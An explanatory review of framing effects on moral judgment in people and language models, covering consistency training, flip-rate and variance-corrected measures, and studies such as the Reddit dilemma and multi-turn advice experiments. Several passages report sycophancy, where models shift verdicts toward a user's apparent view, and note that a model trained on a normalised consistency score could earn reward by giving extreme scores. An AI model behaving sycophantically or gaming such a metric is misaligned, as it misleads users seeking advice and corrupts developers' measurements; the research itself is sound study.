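# Training language models to give the same moral answer however the question is worded, and what that consistency shows

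## Why a moral answer that changes with the wording is a problem

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Further training turns it into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions. People ask these assistants moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or whether a lie to a sister was excusable. The model's answer, or verdict, can change when the user changes only the wording of the question. Consistency training is the general name for methods that try to remove such changes. They reward a model for answering related prompts alike, usually without specifying which answer is right.

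Suppose a doctor could warn a patient's partner about the patient's infection. Suppose also that a model answers yes with probability 0.80 when asked whether the doctor should "warn the partner", but with probability 0.40 when asked whether the doctor should "break the patient's confidence". The facts are the same in both prompts, and so is the act, since the doctor would break the patient's confidence by warning the partner. Yet the model is more likely to advise speaking under the first wording and keeping quiet under the second.

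A rewording is a change to a prompt that leaves every morally relevant fact unchanged. A framing effect is a change in verdict caused by a rewording. Psychologists were studying framing effects in people decades before language models could give moral advice, and philosophers still disagree about what these effects imply.

### Framing effects in people

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance of no deaths and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths. The outcomes are the same in both versions, because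 saving 200 out of 600 people leaves 400 dead. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) recounts that 72 percent of the first group favoured the first programme, compared with 22 percent of the second group.

Philosophical training does not seem to protect against this. In *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Among the philosophers, 79 percent took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32 percent did when they were described in terms of lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about other ways of describing the case, but this made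 no detectable difference. Among the 47 philosophers who claimed both expertise on such effects and a stable prior opinion, the figures were 86 and 42 percent, though a group this small is weak evidence by itself.

The two wordings may differ in content. Mandel, a psychologist whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss, suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it sensible to prefer the sure option in that wording and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the gap shrank to 60 percent against 56 in their participants' second scenario, after each participant had seen a very similar case in the opposite wording. The second scenario used the same type of sentence as the first, so if people were reading "at least" into it, the gap should have stayed the same.

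Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied the words "kill" and "save" in dilemmas with identical outcomes. One was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and a lever would divert it to a side track where one person stands. People agreed more readily with pulling the lever when the wording was about saving the five than when it was about killing the one.

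These experiments are limited as evidence about morality because they ask what people favour or would do, and a preference is not quite a moral judgment. McDonald and colleagues pooled studies of moral judgment specifically, covering 109 articles and 49,564 participants. Where different people saw the different wordings, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Journals publish positive findings more readily than null ones, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.22. For a yes-or-no question that splits opinion about evenly, those effects correspond to gaps of roughly 20 and 9 percentage points, well below the 50 points of the disease problem.

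### The argument that framing undermines moral intuitions

Moral intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs need no support from other beliefs. On this view, a person who understands what torture is may be justified in thinking it wrong without inferring this from anything else. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue against this position in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008). Demaree-Cotton (2014) explains his argument, then disputes it, in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* As she presents it, he argues that if people form intuitions in circumstances where intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, then those intuitions need confirmation by inference. He adds that intuitions are unreliable wherever framing effects influence them, that this happens in many circumstances, and that we ought to know it does. He concludes that nobody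 in those circumstances is justified in relying on a moral intuition alone.

The argument works without any agreement on which moral claims are true. If a model calls the same act right in one wording and wrong in another, at least one of the two verdicts is mistaken. In the doctor example, suppose the doctor ought to warn the partner. Then the model errs in 20 of 100 runs with the first wording and in 60 of 100 with the second, an average error rate of 40 percent. If she ought to keep silent, the error counts are 80 and 40, and the average is 60 percent. A user who doesn't know what the doctor should do still knows that the model errs at one of those two rates.

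Epistemologists call evidence of this kind a defeater, meaning that it removes or weakens the justification for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If a bathroom scale gives a different reading every time the same person steps on it, that person has no reason to believe the last reading, though it may still be correct. Sinnott-Armstrong likewise concludes that moral beliefs need support from elsewhere, not that they are false or can never be justified.

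Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't set a threshold for how much error is too much, but he treats a 0.45 probability of error as clearly enough to defeat justification. McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, say that the tolerable rate depends on the stakes, so a process reliable enough for small matters may be too unreliable for judgments that can break up a family. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* compare moral judgments with estimates of distance, which also shift with irrelevant features of the scene, such as whether another person is there who could interact with the object. Few people would conclude from this alone that nobody can judge distance, and they would first want to know how large the shifts are.

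### Demaree-Cotton's reply

Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need support, but denies that being subject to a framing effect is enough to make an intuition unreliable. She argues that it is unreliable only if the frame is sufficiently likely to determine the verdict. A frame determines the verdict when changing the frame alone would have led the person to an incompatible one. In her reading, Sinnott-Armstrong assumes that this likelihood is large and never measures it.

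In one experiment from Demaree-Cotton's survey, Nick is selling a car and lies to the buyer, Kathy, about a known defect. Participants rated the lie in one version where Kathy is a stranger and in another where she is a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88 percent rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66 percent when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton subtracts one figure from the other to estimate a 22 percent chance that the order determined a given participant's verdict, and a 78 percent chance that the verdict would have been the same in either order.

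She applied the same subtraction to the studies of moral judgment she could find, most of them about order and a few about wording. On average, 80 percent of judgments stayed the same when the question was reframed. The values ranged from 60 to 96 percent, and only four of the thirty statistically significant effects fell below 70. She thinks 80 percent is probably enough for an initial justification that later evidence could overturn, though she admits that her sense of where the line falls is not very strong. That average is well above the 55 percent implied by Sinnott-Armstrong's example.

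Demaree-Cotton also suspects that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem, because they tend to use hard and outlandish cases about which people have weak opinions. The effect varies even among trolley problems. In one study, changing the order of the cases lowered the share who found it acceptable to divert the trolley from 94 to 78 percent, but the share who found it acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley was 46 percent in one order and 48 in the other. If framing has little effect on firm convictions, everyday moral beliefs should do better than 80 percent. She presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

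McDonald and colleagues object to the subtraction itself, because a difference between two groups is not the probability that a randomly chosen person would have changed her mind. Demaree-Cotton assumes that the frame moves people in one direction only. If some people move the other way, the changes partly cancel out in the totals, so totals of 88 and 66 percent are compatible with anything from 22 to 46 percent of participants changing their verdict. Her 78 percent is therefore the most stability that the data allow, and the least is 54 percent, just under the level that Sinnott-Armstrong finds plainly inadequate. Showing both versions to the same people avoids this problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did so for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

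Even if the 80 percent figure is right, two problems remain. First, Demaree-Cotton herself notes that several frames may act at once outside the laboratory. If three frames acted independently and each left 80 percent of verdicts unchanged, only about half would stay the same under all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). When she wrote, nobody had tested whether frames combine this way. Second, Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) that framing can change the strength of an intuition without changing the verdict. If rewording a question lowers a model's probability of answering yes from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still usually answers yes, but someone who relies on its confidence is misled in at least one of the two cases.

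The human evidence supports Demaree-Cotton's case against distrusting all moral intuitions, but Sinnott-Armstrong's worry still applies to difficult cases with finely balanced considerations, such as the doctor's dilemma. The 40-point gap in the model's answers equals the largest in Demaree-Cotton's survey, and by the same arithmetic as before, between 40 and 80 percent of paired answers would disagree. With a model, a tester can narrow that range by asking the question in both wordings many times.

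People can also repair some of their inconsistencies. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, 1,313 participants rated pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. Any difference within a pair counted as an inconsistency, and 62 percent of first responses were inconsistent. When participants answered again, they reduced 63 percent of those inconsistencies and fully resolved 46 percent, and they did better when both cases appeared on one screen. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's waiting period had no such effect, which suggests that seeing the conflicting cases side by side helps and that general encouragement to reflect is not enough. Developers usually repair a language model's inconsistencies by training it.

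### Post-training, and what it might do to the variation

After its first training, a model can predict text but has no settled way of answering people. To give it one in post-training, developers typically start with example answers and adjust the model's numerical weights to make similar answers more probable. Then the model generates several answers to a prompt, human raters or another model score them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. This process also shapes the model's moral verdicts. If raters tend to prefer answers that protect third parties, the model becomes more likely to answer "yes, warn the partner."

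The usual scoring, however, takes one prompt at a time. A thoughtful yes to the "warn" wording and a thoughtful no to the "confidence" wording can both earn high scores, and the total doesn't reflect the conflict between them. Scoring can also make the inconsistency worse. Where raters favour answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement and produces sycophancy, in which the model shifts its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want. A user who writes of breaking a patient's confidence sounds disapproving, so a sycophantic model will lean toward no.

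Developers have good reasons to want a model's moral answers not to change with the wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that retelling a dilemma from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts across four models. They worry that this is unfair, because the advice a person gets may depend on how skillfully they present their case. A user who dislikes a verdict can also rephrase the question until the model gives one they prefer. A company that tests its model on a single wording learns little about how the model will answer when the public uses others.

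A developer might add a reward for agreement between the two wordings and bring the doctor model to 0.80 on both. The model would be just as consistent at 0.40 or 0.05 on both. A well-founded verdict depends on the morally relevant features of the case, such as the danger to the partner and the patient's claim to secrecy, and on reasons that support it. Training for agreement might produce such verdicts by teaching the model to respond to those features rather than to the overtones of "warn" and "break". Or it might only hide the variation and fix whichever verdict the training happened to favour. Whether it would then have removed the defeater or only the evidence for it is a separate question.

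*Framing Effects* quotes a remark by Kahneman that makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. He wrote that in some cases no underlying preference exists for the frame to distort, and "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". The notes find too little evidence to settle whether this is true of people's ethical judgments. If it is true of a language model, the model has no underlying verdict for training to recover, and the training itself created the steady answer about the doctor.

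## Measuring how far moral answers shift with wording

Before training framing effects out of a model, developers need to know how large those effects are. The simplest measure is the flip rate, which is the share of question pairs on which the model's verdict changes when the same question is worded in two ways. In the doctor example, the model answers yes with probability 0.80 to the "warn" wording and 0.40 to the "confidence" wording. It therefore answers yes then no in 48 percent of pairs (0.80 × 0.60) and no then yes in 8 percent (0.20 × 0.40), for a flip rate of 56 percent.

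### The noise floor

Most of those flips would happen even if the wording stayed the same. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. If it says yes with probability 0.6, two runs disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The flip rate for identical prompts is the noise floor. A tester who doesn't measure it may mistake a 48 percent flip rate for a large framing effect when the wording has no effect.

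The doctor model has a noise floor of 32 percent on the "warn" wording and 48 percent on the "confidence" wording, or 40 percent on average. The change of wording adds only the remaining 16 points. For yes-or-no questions, this remainder is always the square of the gap between the two probabilities (here 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16). If the probabilities are p and q, then

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

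The flip rate is therefore poor at detecting modest framing effects. A 10-point gap between two wordings raises the flip rate by one point, and a tester might need around 10,000 pairs to distinguish that increase from chance.

Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero doesn't solve the problem. The model then always picks the most probable next word, so a one-word verdict will nearly always repeat, but the flip rate only measures whether the probability of yes has crossed one half. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as a complete reversal, and a much larger drop from 0.95 to 0.55 as no change.

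### Estimating the gap between two wordings

A tester can instead ask each wording many times and compare the average answers. Caspar Oesterheld describes a way to do this in a blog post about whether consistency could be used as a measure of a model's competence in philosophy, and perhaps as a training target. He applied it to models' ratings of critiques in philosophy and other conceptual subjects, not to moral verdicts, but it works for any answer that a tester can code as a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

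Let X be the model's answer to one wording and Y its answer to the other. Both vary from run to run, and E[X] and E[Y] are their averages over infinitely many runs. Oesterheld wants to estimate (E[X] − E[Y])², the squared difference between these averages. Running each wording n times and squaring the difference between the two sample averages gives too high a result on average, because two samples rarely have exactly the same average even when they come from the same source.

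Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.6 under both wordings, and a tester runs each wording ten times. The true squared difference is zero, but the sample averages will usually differ by chance, and their squared difference will average 0.048. A real gap of 22 percentage points would give about the same figure (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.048), so a model unaffected by wording would appear to have a substantial framing effect.

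Oesterheld corrects for this by subtracting the amount that chance contributes:

(sample average of X − sample average of Y)² − (Var X + Var Y)/n

Var X is the variance of X, the average squared distance of individual answers from their mean. For a yes-or-no answer it is p(1 − p), or 0.24 when p is 0.6. In the example the correction is (0.24 + 0.24)/10 = 0.048, which exactly removes the spurious effect. The tester doesn't know the true variances but can estimate them without bias from two or more runs of each wording. If the doctor model said yes in 16 of 20 runs under the "warn" wording and 8 of 20 under the "confidence" wording, the raw squared difference would be 0.16 and the corrected estimate would be about 0.14.

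With a single run of each wording, the squared difference between two answers is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, so its average is the flip rate, and the correction is the noise floor. More runs make the correction smaller and the estimate more precise.

The corrected estimate can be negative, even though a square can't be. If both wordings happen to get 12 yeses out of 20, the observed difference is zero, and the tester subtracts a positive number from it. This is harmless when averaging over many questions, but replacing the negative values with zero would bring back the bias. Oesterheld uses squares only for technical reasons, since he is fairly sure that no unbiased estimate of the plain difference exists. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight, so one question with a 40-point gap counts as much as four questions with 20-point gaps.

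A model that gives every question about the same score will still look perfectly consistent. Oesterheld faced this risk because some of his randomly generated prompts contained only examples with very low ratings, which a model might copy by rating everything low. He therefore divides the estimate by the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset. The result compares how much the scores differ between two versions of the same item with how much they differ between items that mostly deserve different scores. If two models' scores both shift by 5 points when a question is reworded, but the standard deviation across questions is 30 points for one model and 5 for the other, their normalised inconsistencies are about 0.03 and 1.

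Oesterheld admits that this fix has a flaw, because a model can improve its result by spreading out its scores, even in ways that don't make consistency harder. Suppose half the questions in a moral dataset are plainly about wrong acts and half about harmless ones, and a model scores them 0.1 and 0.9. If it moves to 0 and 1, the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and its measured inconsistency on a few hard cases falls by 36 percent even though its scores on those cases haven't changed. Oesterheld also points out that frequent scores of 0 and 1 may make it easier to stay consistent. The flaw matters more for training than for measurement, because a model trained on this quantity could earn reward by giving more extreme scores.

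### Scoring open-ended advice

People often ask open-ended questions when they want moral advice, and a model may reply, "She should tell him, but gently, and not tonight." *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) describes an older measure for such answers. The researchers had one model write five paraphrases of each moral question and kept those that an automatic check rated as close in meaning but different in wording. The model under test answered every paraphrase. A language model then condensed each answer into a "rule of thumb", a short general moral judgment about behaviour.

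To compare the rules, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They treated the rules as points in a network and gave each rule a share based on how closely it resembled the others. They then computed the entropy of these shares, which measures how even they are, and multiplied it by the average similarity. They intend a higher score to mean greater consistency. The printed formulas contain an error, since they would normally give scores above 1, so anyone reusing the measure should check it against the released code.

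The eleven models Bonagiri and colleagues tested are now outdated. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers scored highest, at 0.681, ahead of GPT-4's at 0.641. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, scored 0.243. These scores have no natural unit, and 0.681 doesn't mean that 68 percent of the verdicts agreed. The scores correlated at 0.56 with human judgments of whether pairs of answers were equivalent, or 0.59 when Bonagiri and colleagues scored the rules of thumb instead of the answers. Similarity of meaning is also an imprecise measure of agreement. "She should tell him" and "she should not tell him" share nearly every word, so a similarity measure may place them close together even though they are opposite verdicts.

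In an experiment that bears on the noise floor, they asked the same question five times and found that consistency fell as they raised the temperature, as expected. When they asked five paraphrases instead, consistency hardly changed with temperature. The answers to paraphrases still differed at low temperatures, where random sampling contributes little, so those differences must have come mostly from the wording.

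### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

In a 2026 study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. The four models gave 129,156 judgments, choosing among five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or the post gave too little information. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

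Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view changes retold the story in the first person without the forum's slang, or in the third person. Persuasion cues added a sentence, such as one in which the narrator felt guilty or reported that friends agreed with them. In a separate experiment on answer format, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt (a separate message developers use for standing instructions), or gave the dilemma with no instructions.

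The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. The "identical runs" row is their noise floor.

| Change | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical runs | 6.2 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edits | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Point of view | 22.8 | 27.0 | 17.2 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Persuasion cues | 10.7 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
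| Explanation first | 13.0 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| System prompt | 11.0 | 19.0 | 39.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| No instructions | 53.0 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 69.0 | 55.0 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5 percent flip rate for surface edits lies within the noise, but the edits probably do change a few verdicts. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous, whereas their flip rate compares one run with the most common verdict of three. If a model chooses between two verdicts and gives its usual one 95 percent of the time, three runs will fail to be unanimous in 14 percent of cases, but one further run will differ from the majority in only about 6 percent. With two possible verdicts, the right floor is between a third and two thirds of the one they report, which would put the average at roughly 3 to 6 percent. The mismatch would also explain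 why DeepSeek V3's verdicts appear to change less often after an edit than on plain repetition.

The point-of-view figure is far above any plausible noise floor, but it doesn't isolate the effect of point of view. The prompt for the original posts asked whether the writer was "the asshole" and offered the forum's own labels, while the labels for the retold posts said who was "at fault". Someone can be at fault through an honest mistake without being an asshole, so some of the 24.3 percent may come from the change of labels.

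The figures for answer format need even more caution because they come from 100 unaltered posts, chosen so that four of the verdicts were equally common. In the full set, 55.6 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, and these changed least often. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of cases where the verdict changes easily, and its 22.5 and 22.8 percent can't be compared directly with the 7.5 percent for surface edits. The results do show that a developer's choice of format can matter a good deal, and that models differ in which choices affect their verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 percent of Claude's.

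The 55 percent for prompts without instructions is the least reliable number in the table. The models answered in free prose, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model sort the answers into the five verdicts. On 59 test answers, this classifier agreed with one human rater 48 percent of the time and with the other 56 percent, while the two raters agreed with each other 68 percent of the time, so many of the apparent flips may be sorting errors. The classifier did much better on the simpler question of whether the answer blamed the narrator at all. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that without instructions, the models tended to offer support and practical advice, and the share of answers blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Someone who only describes a quarrel may therefore get much less criticism than someone who asks for a verdict.

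A flip rate also doesn't show which way verdicts moved. When the narrator reported that most people thought they had overreacted, 11.6 percent of verdicts flipped, but the models' verdicts shifted toward blaming the narrator by only 4.3 percentage points overall. Many flips must have gone the other way or not changed whether the narrator was blamed. Across all the rewritten posts, 58 percent of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest changed only whether the other party was.

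A model's answer was more likely to flip after a post was rewritten if its answers had already varied when it was asked about the same post repeatedly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimate that flips were about twice as likely on posts with highly varied answers as on posts with nearly uniform ones. Some of that relationship is automatic, because a model that is close to evenly split will often flip by chance. But a small change in wording can also change the answer more easily when a case is finely balanced, which fits the evidence that framing effects in people are larger where opinions are weak.

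Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and found that this improved consistency only slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured formats in 69.2 percent of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8 percent without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in 61.3 percent of cases, compared with 58.6 percent for the ordinary version.

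### Conversations with several turns

A single prompt is a poor model of how people seek advice, since they usually add considerations as they go. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half about decisions an AI agent might face. It tested GPT-5.4-pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all more recent than the models in the Reddit study. Developers replace their models every few months, so the results may not hold for these models' successors.

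In each conversation, a simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, then asked what to do. Tennant and colleagues varied the order of the two reasons and whether they came in one message or two. In some conversations, the user also stated an opinion, remarked on the weather or introduced a new and relevant fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each recommendation on a nine-step scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). It gave exactly the same rating as human raters 86 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 94 percent of the time.

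No model met every criterion. The weather did not affect any of the four models' recommendations. Three models' recommendations shifted toward the user's stated opinion by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale, while Claude's did not shift significantly. These averages are small, but individual recommendations shifted by as much as 1.5 points. Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the recommendation between acting and not acting in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the reasons over two messages switched it in 10 to 24 percent.

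Tennant and colleagues ran the four tested models at temperature zero with one random seed each, and they note that commercial models aren't fully repeatable even then. Without repeated runs, they can't tell how many of those flips might have occurred if they had held the same conversation twice. Random variation can't explain the direction of the order effect, however. When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to whichever came second, and the effect was highly significant for each model. When both reasons came in one message, the average effect of order was not significant. A user who raises her strongest objection last is therefore likely to get somewhat different advice from one who opens with it.

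The relevant new facts served as a check for models that never change their answers, much as Oesterheld's division by variance guards against a model that gives everything the same score. In one conversation, the model had urged a hotel guest to expose the management's abuses, and the guest then reported that armed guards would search her devices before she could leave. On the everyday dilemmas, such facts moved the models' recommendations by up to 0.66 points in the appropriate direction, but moved Claude's by at most 0.4. On the dilemmas about AI agents, Claude's recommendations moved by only 0.15 when the new fact favoured acting, though they still responded to facts that counted against acting. Claude's resistance to the user's opinion may therefore come partly from a general tendency not to change its recommendations, which a test that used only irrelevant changes would have counted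 in its favour.

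## Deciding which changes of wording should leave the verdict alone

Tennant and colleagues had to decide that the armed guards mattered and the weather didn't before they could fault a model for ignoring the guards or credit it for ignoring the weather. A developer who trains a model for consistency has to decide whether the difference matters in every pair of prompts in the training set. Training will penalise the model for answering two prompts differently if the developer has treated them as the same question, so treating them that way by mistake will teach the model to overlook a difference that matters.

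### Invariance and equivariance

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring related answers together instead of one at a time. Their scheme uses two relations. R holds between prompts that belong together, and S holds between answers that fit together. The score is

φ = 1[R → S] − 1

where the bracketed term is 1 if the statement "if R holds, then S holds" is true, and 0 if it is false. The score is therefore −1 when the prompts belong together but the answers don't fit, and 0 in every other case. A pair that R doesn't cover always scores 0, so the model can answer it in any way without penalty. Training objectives differ in how they use such a score, but all of them need someone to specify R.

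In the simplest case, changing the prompt should leave the answer the same. Pres and colleagues call this invariance and write it as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is a prompt, f(x) is the model's answer and g is a change to the prompt. In their main example, g changes only what the user seems to prefer, and a model that shifts its answer is sycophantic. For a moral example, suppose x asks whether a father may read his daughter's diary and lists "yes" before "no". If g lists "no" first, the verdict should not change.

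Sometimes the answer should change in a particular way. This property is called equivariance and is written f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is a change to the answer. Pres and colleagues illustrate it with factual claims, where a model that accepts a statement should reject whatever contradicts it. In the diary case, g could turn "Is it permissible for him to read it?" into "Is it wrong for him to read it?", and g′ would swap yes and no. Answering yes to both questions is a contradiction, even though the two answers are identical. If g exchanges the names of Ana and Ben throughout the story of their quarrel, any blame previously placed on Ana should move to Ben.

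Choosing g′ can involve a moral claim. If she is free either to tell him or to keep quiet, the correct answer to both "Must she tell him?" and "Must she keep quiet?" is no. A developer who trains the model to answer yes to one question whenever it answers no to the other will teach it that she always has a duty to do one or the other.

### Clear rewordings, disputed ones and changes of fact

The table lists some common changes and who would object if training required the same verdict on both prompts.

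| Change | Example | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | "Yes or no?" / "No or yes?" | Almost nobody |
| Synonyms | "begin the treatment" / "start the treatment" | Almost nobody |
| First or third person | "May I read my daughter's diary?" / "May he read his daughter's diary?" | People who think a model should allow for a narrator's bias |
| Lives saved or lost | "200 people will be saved" / "400 people will die" | People who think the two sentences imply different starting points |
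| Acting or allowing | "open the gate" / "leave the gate open" | People who think doing harm is worse than allowing it |
| A promise | "She is late" / "She is late, though she promised not to be" | Almost everyone, apart from some consequentialists |
| Consent | "with his agreement" / "without his agreement" | Almost everyone |

On most moral theories, if one person may do something, so may anyone else in exactly the same situation. The verdict on the diary should then not depend on whether the father or a neighbour tells the story. But the father has an interest in the verdict and may have left out his daughter's side, so a careful adviser might discount his account. Some of the point-of-view flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found may therefore reflect reasonable caution. A tester could check whether the model is harsher on narrators who speak for themselves, as it should be if caution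 explains the flips.

The dispute about lives saved and lost is about the starting point, meaning what would happen if no one acted. In both versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, readers learn that the disease will otherwise kill 600 people. Without that information, "400 people will die" could describe a programme that kills people who were in no danger. Someone who thinks that harming people is worse than failing to help them would then have a good reason to judge the two versions differently.

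### How two developers would build different training sets

Suppose a river is about to flood. If a gate is open, the water will drown one person in a cottage. If the gate is shut, the water will drown five people downstream instead. In the first prompt, the gate is shut and its keeper asks whether she may open it. In the second, the gate is already open and she asks whether she may leave it open. In both cases, one person dies if she does what she is asking about, and five die if she doesn't.

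Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes, so a consequentialist developer would list these prompts as the same question. Other philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. A developer who agrees might say that the keeper may leave the gate open but may not open it, because opening it would drown someone who was safe. This developer would leave the pair off the list.

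If a model's probability of answering yes is 0.9 for leaving the gate open and 0.3 for opening it, the first developer sees a framing effect of 60 points, which adds 36 points to the flip rate on this pair. The second sees a model whose answers reflect a real moral distinction and may need no correction. Training on the first developer's list would push the two probabilities together. The model would then learn to treat doing and allowing harm as equivalent, even though nobody had specified which verdict was right.

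The same disagreement limits Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing effects, which works only if the two descriptions are alike in every morally relevant respect. Someone who accepts the distinction between doing and allowing can deny that the two descriptions of the gate are alike in this way, and can hold that both of the model's usual answers are correct.

People can disagree about whether a change of fact should affect the verdict, even when the change is obvious. Suppose a woman promised her dying uncle that she would keep his letters, and nobody else knows about the promise. A strict consequentialist may say the promise is irrelevant if breaking it makes nobody's life worse. The consequentialist would then treat the prompts with and without the promise as the same question, and most other people would say this trains the model to ignore promises.

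### Over-invariance and paraphrases written by a model

A model is over-invariant if it keeps the same verdict when a morally relevant fact has changed. Suppose the patient in the doctor's dilemma has asked the doctor to warn his partner. The doctor no longer has a secret to keep, so a model that still advises silence is over-invariant. Pres and colleagues accept that enforcing consistency could cause "harmful rigidity", but leave open when it would. Testers can look for over-invariance with contrast pairs, which are pairs of cases that differ in a morally relevant fact.

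Training can cause over-invariance if some of the prompts listed as equivalent are not. A developer who needs thousands of paraphrases will probably have a language model write them. Pres and colleagues suggest that another language model, or a checking program built for the task, could decide whether two prompts mean the same thing. But the right verdict can depend on a short phrase. To make the wording smoother, a model might change "While he was in hospital she read his messages, as he had asked her to" to "She read his messages while he was in hospital." If that pair enters the training set, the model being trained is rewarded for giving the same verdict with and without permission.

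A paraphrase can also add a fact, as when "She secretly read his messages" implies concealment that the original doesn't mention. An automatic similarity score will often miss both kinds of error because most of the words stay the same, and a model acting as judge may miss the same phrases as the model that wrote the paraphrase. If 2 percent of 10,000 paraphrases dropped a statement of consent, 200 pairs would train the model to treat consent as irrelevant. These errors wouldn't cancel out, because they would all bias the model in the same direction.

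Human checks help if the reviewers apply a strict enough standard. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reviewers confirmed that the rewrites they checked kept the core conflict, but a rewrite can keep the conflict and still add or drop a relevant detail. For example, some people would blame the narrator less because of the added line about the narrator's guilt.

### An experiment with changes of context

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied changes that fall between rewordings and changes of fact. They started from dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each, with instructions to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same. After a manual review, 302 dilemmas and 585 variants remained.

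In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variant adds a recording of the hostages screaming and pleading. In the relational variant, the hostages are "your family".

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both now have successors. They gave each model each version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question formats and two option orders. They averaged the answers before comparing versions, which removed much of the random variation and the effect of option order.

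The variants made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule. Most of the average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and the consequentialist variants had the largest effect across all models. How far a model shifted had little to do with how often it broke the rule in the original dilemmas, so a model that seems strict on the originals may still shift when the context changes.

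They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted by about 12 points when the case involved someone close to them, 11 when it described suffering vividly and 8 when it spelled out the benefits. For most models, by contrast, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. The human figures are rough because each participant saw only one of the four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version.

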